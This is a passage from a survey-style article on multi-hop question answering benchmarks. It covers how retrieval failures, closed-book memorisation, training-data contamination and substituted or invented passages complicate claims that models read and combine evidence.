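| Neither | 31% | 32% | 16% |

Success on the second sub-question made a large difference. Once a system could answer the second, success on the first made no difference for DFGN and only a modest one for the others. Systems that mostly skip the first step would produce this pattern, which agrees with what Trivedi and colleagues found by removing paragraphs.

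### Recent models on MuSiQue

Researchers now often use MuSiQue for such tests because its questions come with the steps needed to answer them. It is still difficult for models. *Toryx Stratum* (2026) reports a test of eleven models on October 5, 2026. The five best were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The other six scored between 31.3 and 49.7 EM. However, a wrong answer on MuSiQue can have causes other than failing to combine facts.

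In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave nine models MuSiQue's sub-questions and their answers and asked which sub-questions depended on which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.994 F1 and GPT-5 scored 0.986. This task is easy when a sub-question such as "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" contains the answer to an earlier one. When the models also had to answer the sub-questions from the paragraphs, Claude's answers scored 0.697 and GPT-5's scored 0.468, below the 0.625 of the older Llama-3.1-70B. Differences in wording may explain part of GPT-5's low score, because F1 for answers counts the words shared with the reference answer.

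In a harder task, the models had to work out the steps themselves. Claude found 97% of the steps in two-hop questions and 92% in four-hop questions, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 92% to 59%. Liu and colleagues caution that a model's written plan may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the strongest models they tested can break a question into the right steps.

Smaller models often overlook a fact they could have used. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed two gold documents among 16 distractors and varied their positions. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue's two-hop questions correctly with both gold documents near the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each place. The mixed result is closer to the worse score, as if the fact that was harder to notice limited the whole chain. Moving the two documents further apart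 within the same third of the text made little difference.

When Zhang and colleagues told the models which two documents to use, accuracy for documents near the end rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points. The instruction also meant that the models didn't have to search 18 documents, so some of the gain may come from an easier task. When allowed to reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B did about as well with the distractors as with the gold documents alone.

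A model that can answer each step of a question separately may still fail to answer the whole question at once. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had small Qwen3.5 models answer MuSiQue's sub-questions in order, inserting each answer into the next question. In the first round, on two-hop questions, the model with 2 billion parameters got 45% of the final answers right, and the one with 9 billion got 65%. Most errors arose at the last step. Training the models on these imperfect answers made them better at answering complete questions without seeing the steps, including four-hop questions before they had trained on any. Training them on their own direct answers to the complete questions helped very little.

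The strongest evidence that a model used the text comes from questions it can't answer from memory. Yun and colleagues created such questions by basing versions of MuSiQue questions on invented facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 50.9 EM on these, compared with 59.1 on the originals. Without the paragraphs it scored zero, so its correct answers must have come from the text. But it may have found them by using only the last step of each question. This is possible even with the added false chains, because a model could look for the one passage with the relation that the question asks about.

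## Searching all of Wikipedia for the evidence

A system that receives HotpotQA's ten paragraphs can often find the answer because only one paragraph describes the right type of thing. In the open-domain setting, it receives only the question and must search a collection that may describe thousands of things of that type. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* therefore suggests open-domain testing as one way to make multi-hop questions require both facts. But a system may then answer wrongly only because its search failed.

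### The retriever and the reader

Running a neural network over every paragraph of Wikipedia for each question would take far too long. Like DrQA, most open-domain systems therefore use a fast retriever to select a few passages and a separate reader, which can look for the answer only in those passages.

For HotpotQA's open-domain test, Yang and colleagues used a collection of more than 5 million paragraphs, the opening paragraph of each Wikipedia article. Their retriever works as follows:

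1. It looks up which paragraphs contain each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, in the question.
2. It keeps the paragraphs with at least one match. If more than 5,000 remain, it requires two matches, then three, and so on until there are 5,000 or fewer.
3. It ranks these, giving more weight to rare words and pairs, and passes the top ten to the reader.

This works well when the question names the subject of the passage. A multi-hop question usually leaves out the name of the bridge entity, so the second passage may share almost no words with it. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster built by Mack Rides, so the reader needs a passage about the company. That passage may not mention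 the roller coaster, and words like "country" and "manufactured" occur in many others. The search fails in the same way on HotpotQA's question about the bonobo, which never mentions bonobos.

Yang and colleagues used the same reader network in both settings, so the differences below come from the paragraphs it received. The scores are F1, measured on the test sets for the top two rows and on the development set for the others.

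| | Ten paragraphs supplied | Ten paragraphs retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 59.0 | 34.4 |
| Supporting facts | 66.6 | 40.7 |
| Answers to bridge questions | 59.1 | 30.4 |
| Answers to comparison questions | 55.1 | 50.7 |

Bridge questions lost 29 points, while comparison questions lost only 4. A comparison question usually names both things it compares, so the retriever can find both articles by name. Overall, the ten retrieved paragraphs included about 56% of the gold ones.

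Most of the questions are clear enough to search with. Yang and colleagues told the workers to use complete names, so few of the questions are like NewsQA's "who was acquitted", which makes sense only beside its article. The filter that kept hard questions for the test did not make the search harder. The gold paragraphs ranked about as low in the search results for questions that the filtering network had answered easily as they did for the test questions.

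### Separating finding from reading

Min, Wallace and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty comes from the search. They gave their single-hop BERT, which reads one paragraph at a time, four different sets of paragraphs:

| Paragraphs supplied | F1 |
|---|---|
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 67.1 |
| 10 retrieved paragraphs | 38.4 |
| 500 retrieved paragraphs | 39.1 |
| 500 retrieved paragraphs and the gold paragraphs | 53.1 |

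Retrieving fifty times as many paragraphs raised the score by less than one point, while adding the gold paragraphs raised it by 14, so even 500 results often lacked a paragraph the model needed. With the gold paragraphs added, the model still scored 14 points lower than in the distractor setting, presumably because it had to find the answer among hundreds more paragraphs. About half of the drop from 67.1 to 39.1 therefore came from failing to find the evidence.

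An open-domain score on its own doesn't reveal this division. Let C be the share of questions for which every gold paragraph reaches the reader, a the reader's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is then

C × a + (1 − C) × b

A system with a poor reader and excellent search can get the same score as one with an excellent reader and poor search. To tell them apart, researchers need to report C and a as well as the total. *Search-GRT* (2026) reports similar figures for a small search model: how often it retrieves the right evidence, and how often it answers correctly when it does.

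In *DetouR*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) report enough figures to fill in the whole formula. They tested four search agents, systems that use a language model to decide what to search for next, on 1,500 questions from each dataset. The reader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, which received ten passages. The table gives averages over the four agents, with answers scored by exact match. The figures for incomplete evidence are calculated from the others.

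| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| All gold pages reached the reader (C) | 67.9% | 64.5% |
| Correct when they did (a) | 51.3% | 43.8% |
| Correct when they did not (b) | about 20% | about 16% |
| Correct overall | 41.4% | 34.1% |
| Correct when given only the gold pages | 57.3% | 48.8% |

On each dataset, the reader had all the gold pages for more than half of the questions it got wrong. Perfect search would have raised this reader's HotpotQA score only to about 57%. A stronger reader would change the share of errors that come from search.

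The agents also answered about a fifth of the HotpotQA questions correctly when a gold page was missing. In those cases the reader may have needed only one of the pages, found the fact on another page, or remembered the answer from training.

The separation is less clear for agents than for a system that searches once, because an agent has to read the first page to know what to look for next. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that was asked where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. Its first search returned the page on Nancy Lincoln, which links to the page on her husband, Thomas Lincoln. The agent failed to identify him as the person to look up and searched for a Joseph Hanks instead. The formula counts this as missing evidence, although the agent failed to use a page it already had. Such mistakes may be common. Of the HotpotQA gold pages that the agents never found, 53 to 73%, depending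 on the agent, were one hyperlink away from a page in the top three results of an earlier search.

### TriviaQA without its documents

Researchers can also use TriviaQA as an open-domain test by ignoring the documents that come with it. Joshi and colleagues left out about 14,500 of their trivia questions because they found no document containing the answer string. A system that finds its own text doesn't need such a document, so an open-domain test can use all 110,495 unfiltered questions and score responses against the trivia writers' answers alone. The text the system reads is then no longer guaranteed to contain the answer.

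TriviaQA's questions suit word-based search much better than bridge questions do, because the extra clues in TriviaQA's questions give the retriever more words to match. The question about Brigham Young mentions the Mormons, Utah and Salt Lake City, and an article about him is likely to mention all three.

Measuring retrieval separately from reading is harder on TriviaQA because nobody marked which passages answer its questions. Researchers often count a search as successful if a retrieved passage contains the answer string. This is distant supervision again, so it also accepts passages that mention the answer without supporting it. For the question about the film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, a sentence that gives only the nationality and director of *The Guns of Navarone* would count as a success.

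### From matching words to searching again

Later retrievers compare meanings instead of words. A neural network converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and converts the question into another. The retriever scores a passage by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results:

score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Training on questions paired with suitable passages makes this score high for matching pairs, so a question about "solid CO2" can match a passage about frozen carbon dioxide. But the question about Lost Gravity isn't similar in meaning to a passage about Mack Rides, so comparing passages with the question alone is unlikely to find that one.

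The next step was to search more than once. Khot and colleagues' method, IRCoT, alternates between reasoning and searching:

1. It searches with the question.
2. A language model reads the results and writes one sentence of reasoning, such as "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides."
3. It searches again with that sentence, which now contains the missing name.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model states an answer or has written eight sentences.

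A separate reader then answers from at most 15 collected paragraphs. With GPT-3 as the language model, repeated search found 11.3 percentage points more of the gold paragraphs than a single search on HotpotQA and 22.6 points more on 2WikiMultihopQA. Answer F1 rose by 7.1 and 13.2 points, respectively. Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, did better with repeated search than the 58-times-larger GPT-3 did with a single search.

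*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) compares all three approaches on MuSiQue, measuring the share of gold paragraphs that appear in the top five results. Word matching found 43.4% and learned vectors 55.1%. Search-R1, a language model trained in 2025 to search repeatedly, found 66.7%.

### Search agents in 2025 and 2026

Developers now build search agents either by giving a general language model instructions or by training it to search, often on HotpotQA. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes a typical setup.

 

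The 2026 paper trains a model on 90,447 HotpotQA questions and lets it search up to four times before it answers. The model can send several queries at once and gets back three passages for each. A program scores the final answer by F1, counting anything below 0.3 as zero, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The score doesn't depend on whether the model read the evidence, so the same answer earns the same score whether it came from memory, from one passage or from combining two.

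Agents usually search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. *TRACE* (2026) explains that a local copy always returns the same results for the same query, whereas a live search engine's results change over time. The correct answers to some questions also change. Buddy Hield has left the Sacramento Kings since a HotpotQA worker asked which team he played for, so an agent that found his current team would be marked wrong.

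Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *STEPER*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the step-by-step searches of a 70-billion-parameter one. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, used GPT-4o without further training. Their system splits a question into sub-questions, searches for each in turn, and accepts a finding only after the model checks that a retrieved paragraph supports it. *GRASP* also splits the question, but searches short factual statements that a language model extracted from the passages beforehand. The paper compares this with a version of IRCoT that searches a network of extracted facts. The table gives exact match scores, with the approximate number of passages searched in brackets.

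| System | Language model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT with Chen and colleagues' additions | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 (5.2 million) | 38.0 (0.4 million) |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 (5.2 million) | 63.6 (0.4 million) |
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-4o | 58.3 (5.2 million) | not tested |
| *GRASP* | Gemini-3-flash | 63.1 (9,800) | 73.7 (6,100) |
| IRCoT version tested in *GRASP* | Gemini-3-flash | 67.8 (9,800) | 71.7 (6,100) |

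None of these systems uses the strongest models of late 2026. The rows also differ in model, method and collection size, so the table can't show which of these differences produced the higher scores.

Agents still waste many of their searches. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 22% of follow-up searches on HotpotQA and 28% on 2WikiMultihopQA nearly repeated an earlier query, and these found almost no new gold pages. The researchers replaced such queries with searches for pages linked from those already retrieved, and favoured linked pages when choosing what to give the reader. Together, the changes raised exact match by an average of 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 4.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

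Part of this gain may come from how the datasets were made. Yang and colleagues gave most workers two pages joined by a hyperlink, and Ho and colleagues required the starting entity's summary to mention the bridge entity. Following links therefore retraces the steps used to build many of the questions. In live web search, where results rarely include such links, the average gain was small.

### Collections much smaller than Wikipedia

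2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue come with a few paragraphs for each question but no large collection to search. Khot and colleagues made a collection for each dataset by pooling the paragraphs from its questions, and many later studies have done the same. Researchers often still call this setting "open-domain", although the collections vary widely in size. Jeong and colleagues report a collection of 5 million paragraphs for both HotpotQA and MuSiQue in their results table, but about 84,000 for MuSiQue in their appendix. Bänziger and colleagues pooled only the validation questions' paragraphs, about 56,700 documents for 2WikiMultihopQA and 26,300 for MuSiQue. The *GRASP* experiments used only the passages that came with 1,000 questions from each dataset.

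A larger collection makes the gold passage harder to retrieve because every extra passage can outrank it. Suppose that one passage in 10,000 matches a query better than the gold passage does. In a collection of 6,100 passages, the gold passage will usually rank first or second. In a collection of 84,000, about eight passages will outrank it, so a reader given the top ten will probably still receive it. In a collection of 5.2 million, about 520 will outrank it, so the reader won't receive it.

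Real pools are harder to search than this calculation suggests because, unlike random samples of Wikipedia, they include each question's distractors, which the dataset builders chose for their resemblance to the question. For the second hop, however, a small pool removes most of the wrong pages a system could reach by following links. The opening paragraphs in HotpotQA's full collection contain nearly four links on average. In a pool of 9,800 passages, most of the linked pages are probably missing, but the gold page is always there. Up to a fifth of the passages in that pool are gold paragraphs for at least one question.

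Two analyses of errors on MuSiQue fit this explanation. *GRASP*, which searched 11,656 passages, examined 50 wrong answers and traced only eight to retrieval. Jeong and colleagues, who searched 84,000 passages, attribute about 76% of their system's failures to retrieval. Their system also relied on word matching, while *GRASP* used learned vectors, so the size of the collection is only one possible cause of the difference.

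*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) takes a better approach by adding the paragraphs from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue to a full copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The needed facts are then available even if an article has changed, and the search is still difficult because it covers millions of other passages.

### Whether a larger collection removes shortcuts

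Searching a large collection can remove only some of HotpotQA's shortcuts. Some of the 35% of bridge questions with weak distractors may need both facts when the system searches all of Wikipedia, because it includes, for example, many actresses who held a government position. But extra paragraphs won't help with the 34% that contain redundant evidence or describe only one step. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, for example, so adding other companies to the collection doesn't make a second fact necessary to identify him.

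Searching all of Wikipedia may not improve the weak distractors much, because the reader receives only the paragraphs the retriever selects, and Yang and colleagues chose HotpotQA's original distractors with the same kind of word-based search. A retriever that matches shared words will return paragraphs about other nature reserves rather than other animals with former names. The single-hop BERT still scored 53.1 F1 without combining paragraphs when it was given 500 retrieved paragraphs and the gold ones.

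The *GRASP* experiments suggest that repeated search helps more on 2WikiMultihopQA than on HotpotQA. With a single search, Gemini-3-flash scored 57.2 EM on HotpotQA, about nine tenths of its score with *GRASP*. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 36.1, about half its score with *GRASP*. Lee and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which gained 4 points from repeated search on HotpotQA and 9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. This fits the way Ho and colleagues built 2WikiMultihopQA's compositional and inference questions, which don't name the bridge entity and whose answers don't appear in the starting entity's summary.

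Open-domain tests have one advantage for studying comprehension, because an agent leaves a record of its queries. If it searches for Lost Gravity and then for Mack Rides, it has evidently connected the two. But it may have learned the connection during training, before it retrieved any passages. On MuSiQue, Jeong and colleagues' system relies on such knowledge after six unsuccessful queries, when it prompts the language model to guess the answer and then searches for the guess. If a passage supports the guess, the system can cite evidence for an answer that it did not get from reading.

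## Answering from memory instead of from the text

Language models train on huge amounts of web text, usually including Wikipedia, so their training data often already contains the facts stated in a test's passages. TriviaQA questions can often be answered from memory because quiz writers ask about facts they expect some players to know, and many web pages repeat those facts. HotpotQA's builders chose bridge articles from popular Wikipedia pages, and 2WikiMultihopQA's facts appear in both Wikidata and Wikipedia.

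NewsQA questions are harder to answer from memory, since a question like "When were the findings published?" has no single answer without its article. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B's answers from memory agreed with the evidence far more often on TriviaQA than on NewsQA.

### TriviaQA without its documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, tested how well a model could answer questions from memory alone. They named the task closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. They further trained T5, a language model that Google had trained to fill gaps in web text, on TriviaQA's questions and answers without the documents. Before that, they gave one version extra training in filling in names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences.

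*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports the same test for GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned on TriviaQA. The prompt contained zero, one or several solved examples. The table gives exact match scores on TriviaQA's Wikipedia test questions, with BiDAF's 2017 score for comparison.

| System | Text it could read | EM |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | TriviaQA's Wikipedia articles | 40.3 |
| T5, 220 million parameters | None | 29.1 |
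| T5, 3 billion | None | 43.4 |
| T5, 11 billion | None | 50.1 |
| T5, 11 billion, with extra practice | None | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, no solved examples | None | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, one solved example | None | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, several solved examples | None | 71.2 |

By 2020, GPT-3 could answer TriviaQA questions without the evidence documents far better than a 2017 network that read them. Given one solved example, it matched the best open-domain system of the time, which searched 21 million documents. A language model's TriviaQA score is therefore weak evidence of reading unless its closed-book score is also known.

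TriviaQA seems to be unusually easy to answer from memory. Given several solved examples, GPT-3 scored only 29.9 on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search-engine queries. The GPT-3 paper suggests that those queries require finer details from Wikipedia. TriviaQA's extra clues may also help a model recall an answer, as they help a retriever find a passage.

### Closed-book scores on multi-hop questions

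Newer models can answer many multi-hop questions without text. The experiments in *GRASP* include a closed-book test of Gemini-3-flash on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. These are its exact match scores:

| Text supplied | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
| Passages from a single search | 57.2 | 36.1 | 26.6 |
| Passages from *GRASP*'s repeated searches | 63.1 | 73.7 | 50.5 |

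Without any text, the model reached 63% of its best score on HotpotQA, 54% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 35% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's creators tried to remove steps that a model could answer from memory, and its longer chains require more facts.

The two scores of nearly 40 probably don't reflect equal knowledge. About half of 2WikiMultihopQA's questions offer a choice between two answers, so a model could score about 25 by guessing at random on those alone. The same strategy would score only about 10 on HotpotQA. Guessing may also explain why a single search lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score, since a model given incomplete evidence may decline to answer where it would otherwise have guessed.

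Closed-book scores also depend on the model and the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the documents from MuSiQue questions, accuracy fell almost to zero, and most of their small models output "Unanswerable". They concluded that the models had been relying on the documents. But a model that outputs "Unanswerable" without documents may still have memorized some of the answers and may use them when documents are present.

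*Hi-Q* (2026) reports closed-book scores of 29.4 EM on HotpotQA, 23.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 13.1 on MuSiQue for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-5 scored 25.0 on MuSiQue. When GPT-5 rewrote search queries, it often included bridge entities that no search had returned. A search agent can therefore rely partly on memory even when its final answer comes from a passage.

### What the evidence adds

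Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, compared closed-book accuracy with accuracy when the models received only the gold documents. If N is the accuracy with no text and G the accuracy with the gold documents, the gain from the evidence is G − N. These are the results for HotpotQA, with a further figure calculated from them:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
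|---|---|---|---|
| No text (N) | 50.0% | 45.9% | 31.1% |
| Gold documents (G) | 83.8% | 93.2% | 81.1% |
| Gain (G − N) | 33.8 points | 47.3 points | 50.0 points |
| Gain as a share of questions missed without text, (G − N) / (1 − N) | 68% | 87% | 73% |

GPT-5 may have used the text for more than a third of the questions, even though its gain was 33.8 points. The gain leaves out any questions it answered from the text but could also have answered from memory, because its answer would be correct either way. The gain is also a net figure. Out of 100 questions, the documents might have led to 40 new correct answers and 6 new errors.

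The bottom row is a better measure of reading because it shows the gain relative to the questions the model could not answer correctly from memory. By this measure, GPT-5 gained the least from the evidence, although it answered the most questions correctly without it. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests a sample of only 74 questions, so the differences between the models are uncertain.

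On a second dataset, GPT-5 answered 62.9% of the questions without text and 82.9% with the gold documents. The paper's text calls this dataset 2WikiMultihopQA, but its results table calls it WikiHop. Liu and colleagues warn of "benchmark aging," in which developers reuse public tests and their sources in training data, so closed-book scores rise and the tests become less useful for judging retrieval. These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may answer even more of the questions without the text.

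### Knowing a fact and having seen the question

A correct closed-book answer may come from a fact the model learned from ordinary text, from a copy of the test question, or from combining facts it learned separately. A closed-book score doesn't separate these cases.

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports that 71.7% of TriviaQA's test answers also occur in its training set. Annotators compared 1,000 test questions with training questions that had similar answers, and found that 33.6% of the test questions asked for the same fact as a training question.

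In one pair of repeated questions, the first asks for the North Sea island where Saint Aidan and Saint Cuthbert lived, and the second asks for the English island that shares its name with a folk-rock band and where Aidan founded a monastery. But in a sample of 100 repeats from TriviaQA and two other datasets, 81% differed by only one or two words.

The researchers then scored several systems on repeated and new questions. Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves and reads 100 passages, while BART, a language model, answers without retrieving any. The third system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

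| System | All questions, EM | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |
| BART | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Most similar training question | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

BART did slightly worse than copying and got almost no questions right when the answer did not appear in the training set. Reading passages helped Fusion-in-Decoder much more on new questions. The scores in the last column are low partly because questions with new answers tend to ask about less familiar things, since common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to recur in the training set.

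GPT-3 was not trained on TriviaQA's training set, but *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3's web data included most of the test questions with their answers. Joshi and colleagues kept trivia sites out of TriviaQA's evidence, but others could still collect those sites from the web.

### Contamination that filters miss

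Developers try to remove test items from training data by searching for matching strings, but this often misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for such copies in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test item, even if the wording differed.

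Researchers found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. When they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half whose duplicates were left out. At a realistic rate of four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

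Training on duplicates can therefore raise scores on test items that have no duplicates. Olmo 3's accuracy on a related reasoning test did not improve, which suggests that the model learned something specific to the benchmark, but this comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on that test.

These experiments didn't cover the four question-answering datasets, where duplicates are harder to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. A sentence saying that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City is enough to answer the TriviaQA question about him. A developer can delete copies of the question, but deleting every page that states the fact would remove useful knowledge from the model.

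In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another text, and searched public training data separately for the source passages and the test items. They found the source passages of 72% of the items in the first round of ANLI, which uses Wikipedia passages. The longer sentences written for the test appeared in only 1 to 4% of cases. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA also use Wikipedia, so models have probably been trained on many of their paragraphs, whether or not the questions were also in the training data.

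Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted or shuffled words in the items. Models did no better on these damaged items when the source passage was in their training data. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. The same pattern of errors appeared on 368 new items, most based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, so the researchers attribute the models' success on damaged items to shortcuts. That conclusion doesn't automatically extend to closed-book questions, where a model that has seen the source passage may be able to answer from memory.

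### Combining facts without the text

A model may know both facts in a chain and still fail to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes how Press and colleagues documented this failure in 2022 by asking GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They called it the compositionality gap. If f(x) is the answer to the first step and g(f(x)) the answer to the second, the gap is the share of examples for which a model correctly answers

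x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)), but not x → g(f(x))

Naming the capital of Hamlet's country takes two steps, from Hamlet to Denmark and from Denmark to Copenhagen. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three small models on 20 two-step questions of this kind. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-step questions but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40%. The other models answered all or nearly all the single-step questions, but only 12 and 11 of the combined ones. When they failed, they typically stopped at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark".

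Larger models do not automatically close the gap. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that as models grow, they get better at finding the bridge entity but hardly improve at the second step. A language model processes text in a series of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes studies in which earlier layers found the right bridge entity but later ones often failed to use it.

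Poor recall can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years, then states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of a person from the second group without writing any intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached only about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

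All these results come from models that answered directly, without first writing out their reasoning. A model that first writes "Hamlet's country is Denmark" turns the rest of the task into a single-step question. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a correct closed-book answer on MuSiQue may come from two-step reasoning over remembered facts, which would be evidence of reasoning but not of reading. Trivedi and colleagues' probe can misclassify such reasoning as a shortcut.

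A correct closed-book answer also doesn't prove that a model combined separate facts. Many web pages give the birth date of Radiohead's singer in a sentence that also mentions the band, so a model can learn the answer to HotpotQA's two-step question about that date as a single fact.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

Researchers can test whether a model follows the text by making the text disagree with what the model has learned. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this automatically:

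1. They selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. They replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type from the dataset.
3. They compared the model's answers to the original and altered versions, counting only questions it had first answered correctly.

One question is about whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the country declared war on Germany in 1917. The altered passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that still answers "Germany" has not taken its answer from the altered passage.

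Let p(original) be the share of altered items for which the model gives the original answer, and p(substitute) the share for which it gives the new one. The memorisation ratio is

p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

If a model gives the original answer 15 times out of 100, the new one 45 times and something else 40 times, the ratio is 15/60 = 0.25. The ratio leaves out the other 40 answers, although they also show that changing the passage confused the model.

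Longpre and colleagues trained one T5 model on Natural Questions and another on NewsQA. When they replaced the answer in a passage with a different one, the Natural Questions model still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the NewsQA model up to 75%. The models made this error most often on questions they had trained on, so they were partly recalling the training set. During training, they received one passage found by a search. NewsQA's questions are often too vague for a search to find a useful passage, so the NewsQA model may have learned to ignore unhelpful passages and memorise the answers.

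Larger T5 models had higher memorisation ratios. Training on altered passages almost eliminated answering from memory and also improved F1 on unfamiliar data by 4 to 7%. However, altering the passages made some questions unclear. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, they chose the expected answer for 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals.

Treating "Taiwan" as the only right answer is also a problem. The question is about a historical war, and a reader who knows the passage is false has good reason to answer "Germany". The test measures whether a model follows the supplied text over its memory, which is the right behaviour only if the model is told to do so.

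### Replacing all the names

A less confusing approach is to change the text so that the model has no relevant memory. Liu and colleagues replaced all the linked names in a question and its passages with unfamiliar ones of the same type. GPT-4o-mini proposed the replacements, and a check made sure that the facts were still connected in the same way. The researchers then asked each question three times without the passages and rejected it if any response was correct. These are the results for questions based on HotpotQA:

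| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, gold documents | 83.8% | 93.2% | 81.1% |
| Altered questions, no text | 1.4% | 13.5% | 4.1% |
| Altered questions, altered documents | 43.2% | 73.0% | 51.4% |

GPT-5's accuracy with the evidence fell by about 41 points on the altered questions. Losing the help of memory doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. On the original questions, adding the evidence produced a net gain equal to 68% of the questions GPT-5 had missed without it, but GPT-5 answered only 43.2% of the altered questions correctly. The altered passages may have contained inconsistencies, or the models may have treated them as unreliable. Inconsistencies probably don't explain the whole drop either, since Claude lost only 20 points on the same kind of material.

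Gemini-2.5-Pro scored only about 8 points lower on Yun and colleagues' invented versions of MuSiQue questions. The size of the drop evidently depends heavily on how researchers invent the facts. Memory still interferes with evidence in some recent systems, though. One recurring cause of the wrong answers examined in *GRASP* was that Gemini-3-flash overrode a retrieved passage with memorized information.

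*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) changes the model rather than the test, using anonymised training text so that the model learns few facts about particular people and places. These models answered 0.4 to 1.9% of SQuAD questions correctly without the paragraphs, compared with 11.2 to 39.7% for ordinary models of the same sizes. Hermann and colleagues replaced the names in their reading test with codes in 2015 for much the same reason. Anonymising the training data leaves the test passages intact, but the results apply to specially trained models and not to the ones people normally use.

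### Tests built on invented documents

Another way to exclude memory is to invent the facts first and then produce documents that state them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes a test of this kind called RIKER:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties, along with facts about leases and employees.
2. It draws names from shared lists and records how people are related, so that a sales agent named in a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation.
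3. It turns these records into documents using templates that vary the style, order and standard wording. No language model writes the text.
4. It generates questions from the same database, which also supplies the answers. A question about a landlord's total monthly rent, for example, has an answer that the program can calculate from all the relevant leases.
5. It scores the responses by fixed rules.

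About half of the questions need information from one document, and about 40% need information combined from several. The rest ask about people or details that aren't in the documents, and the correct response is that the information is unknown or not applicable. A model can't have learned the particular rents or names in training, so it can't answer "What is the monthly rent?" from memory.

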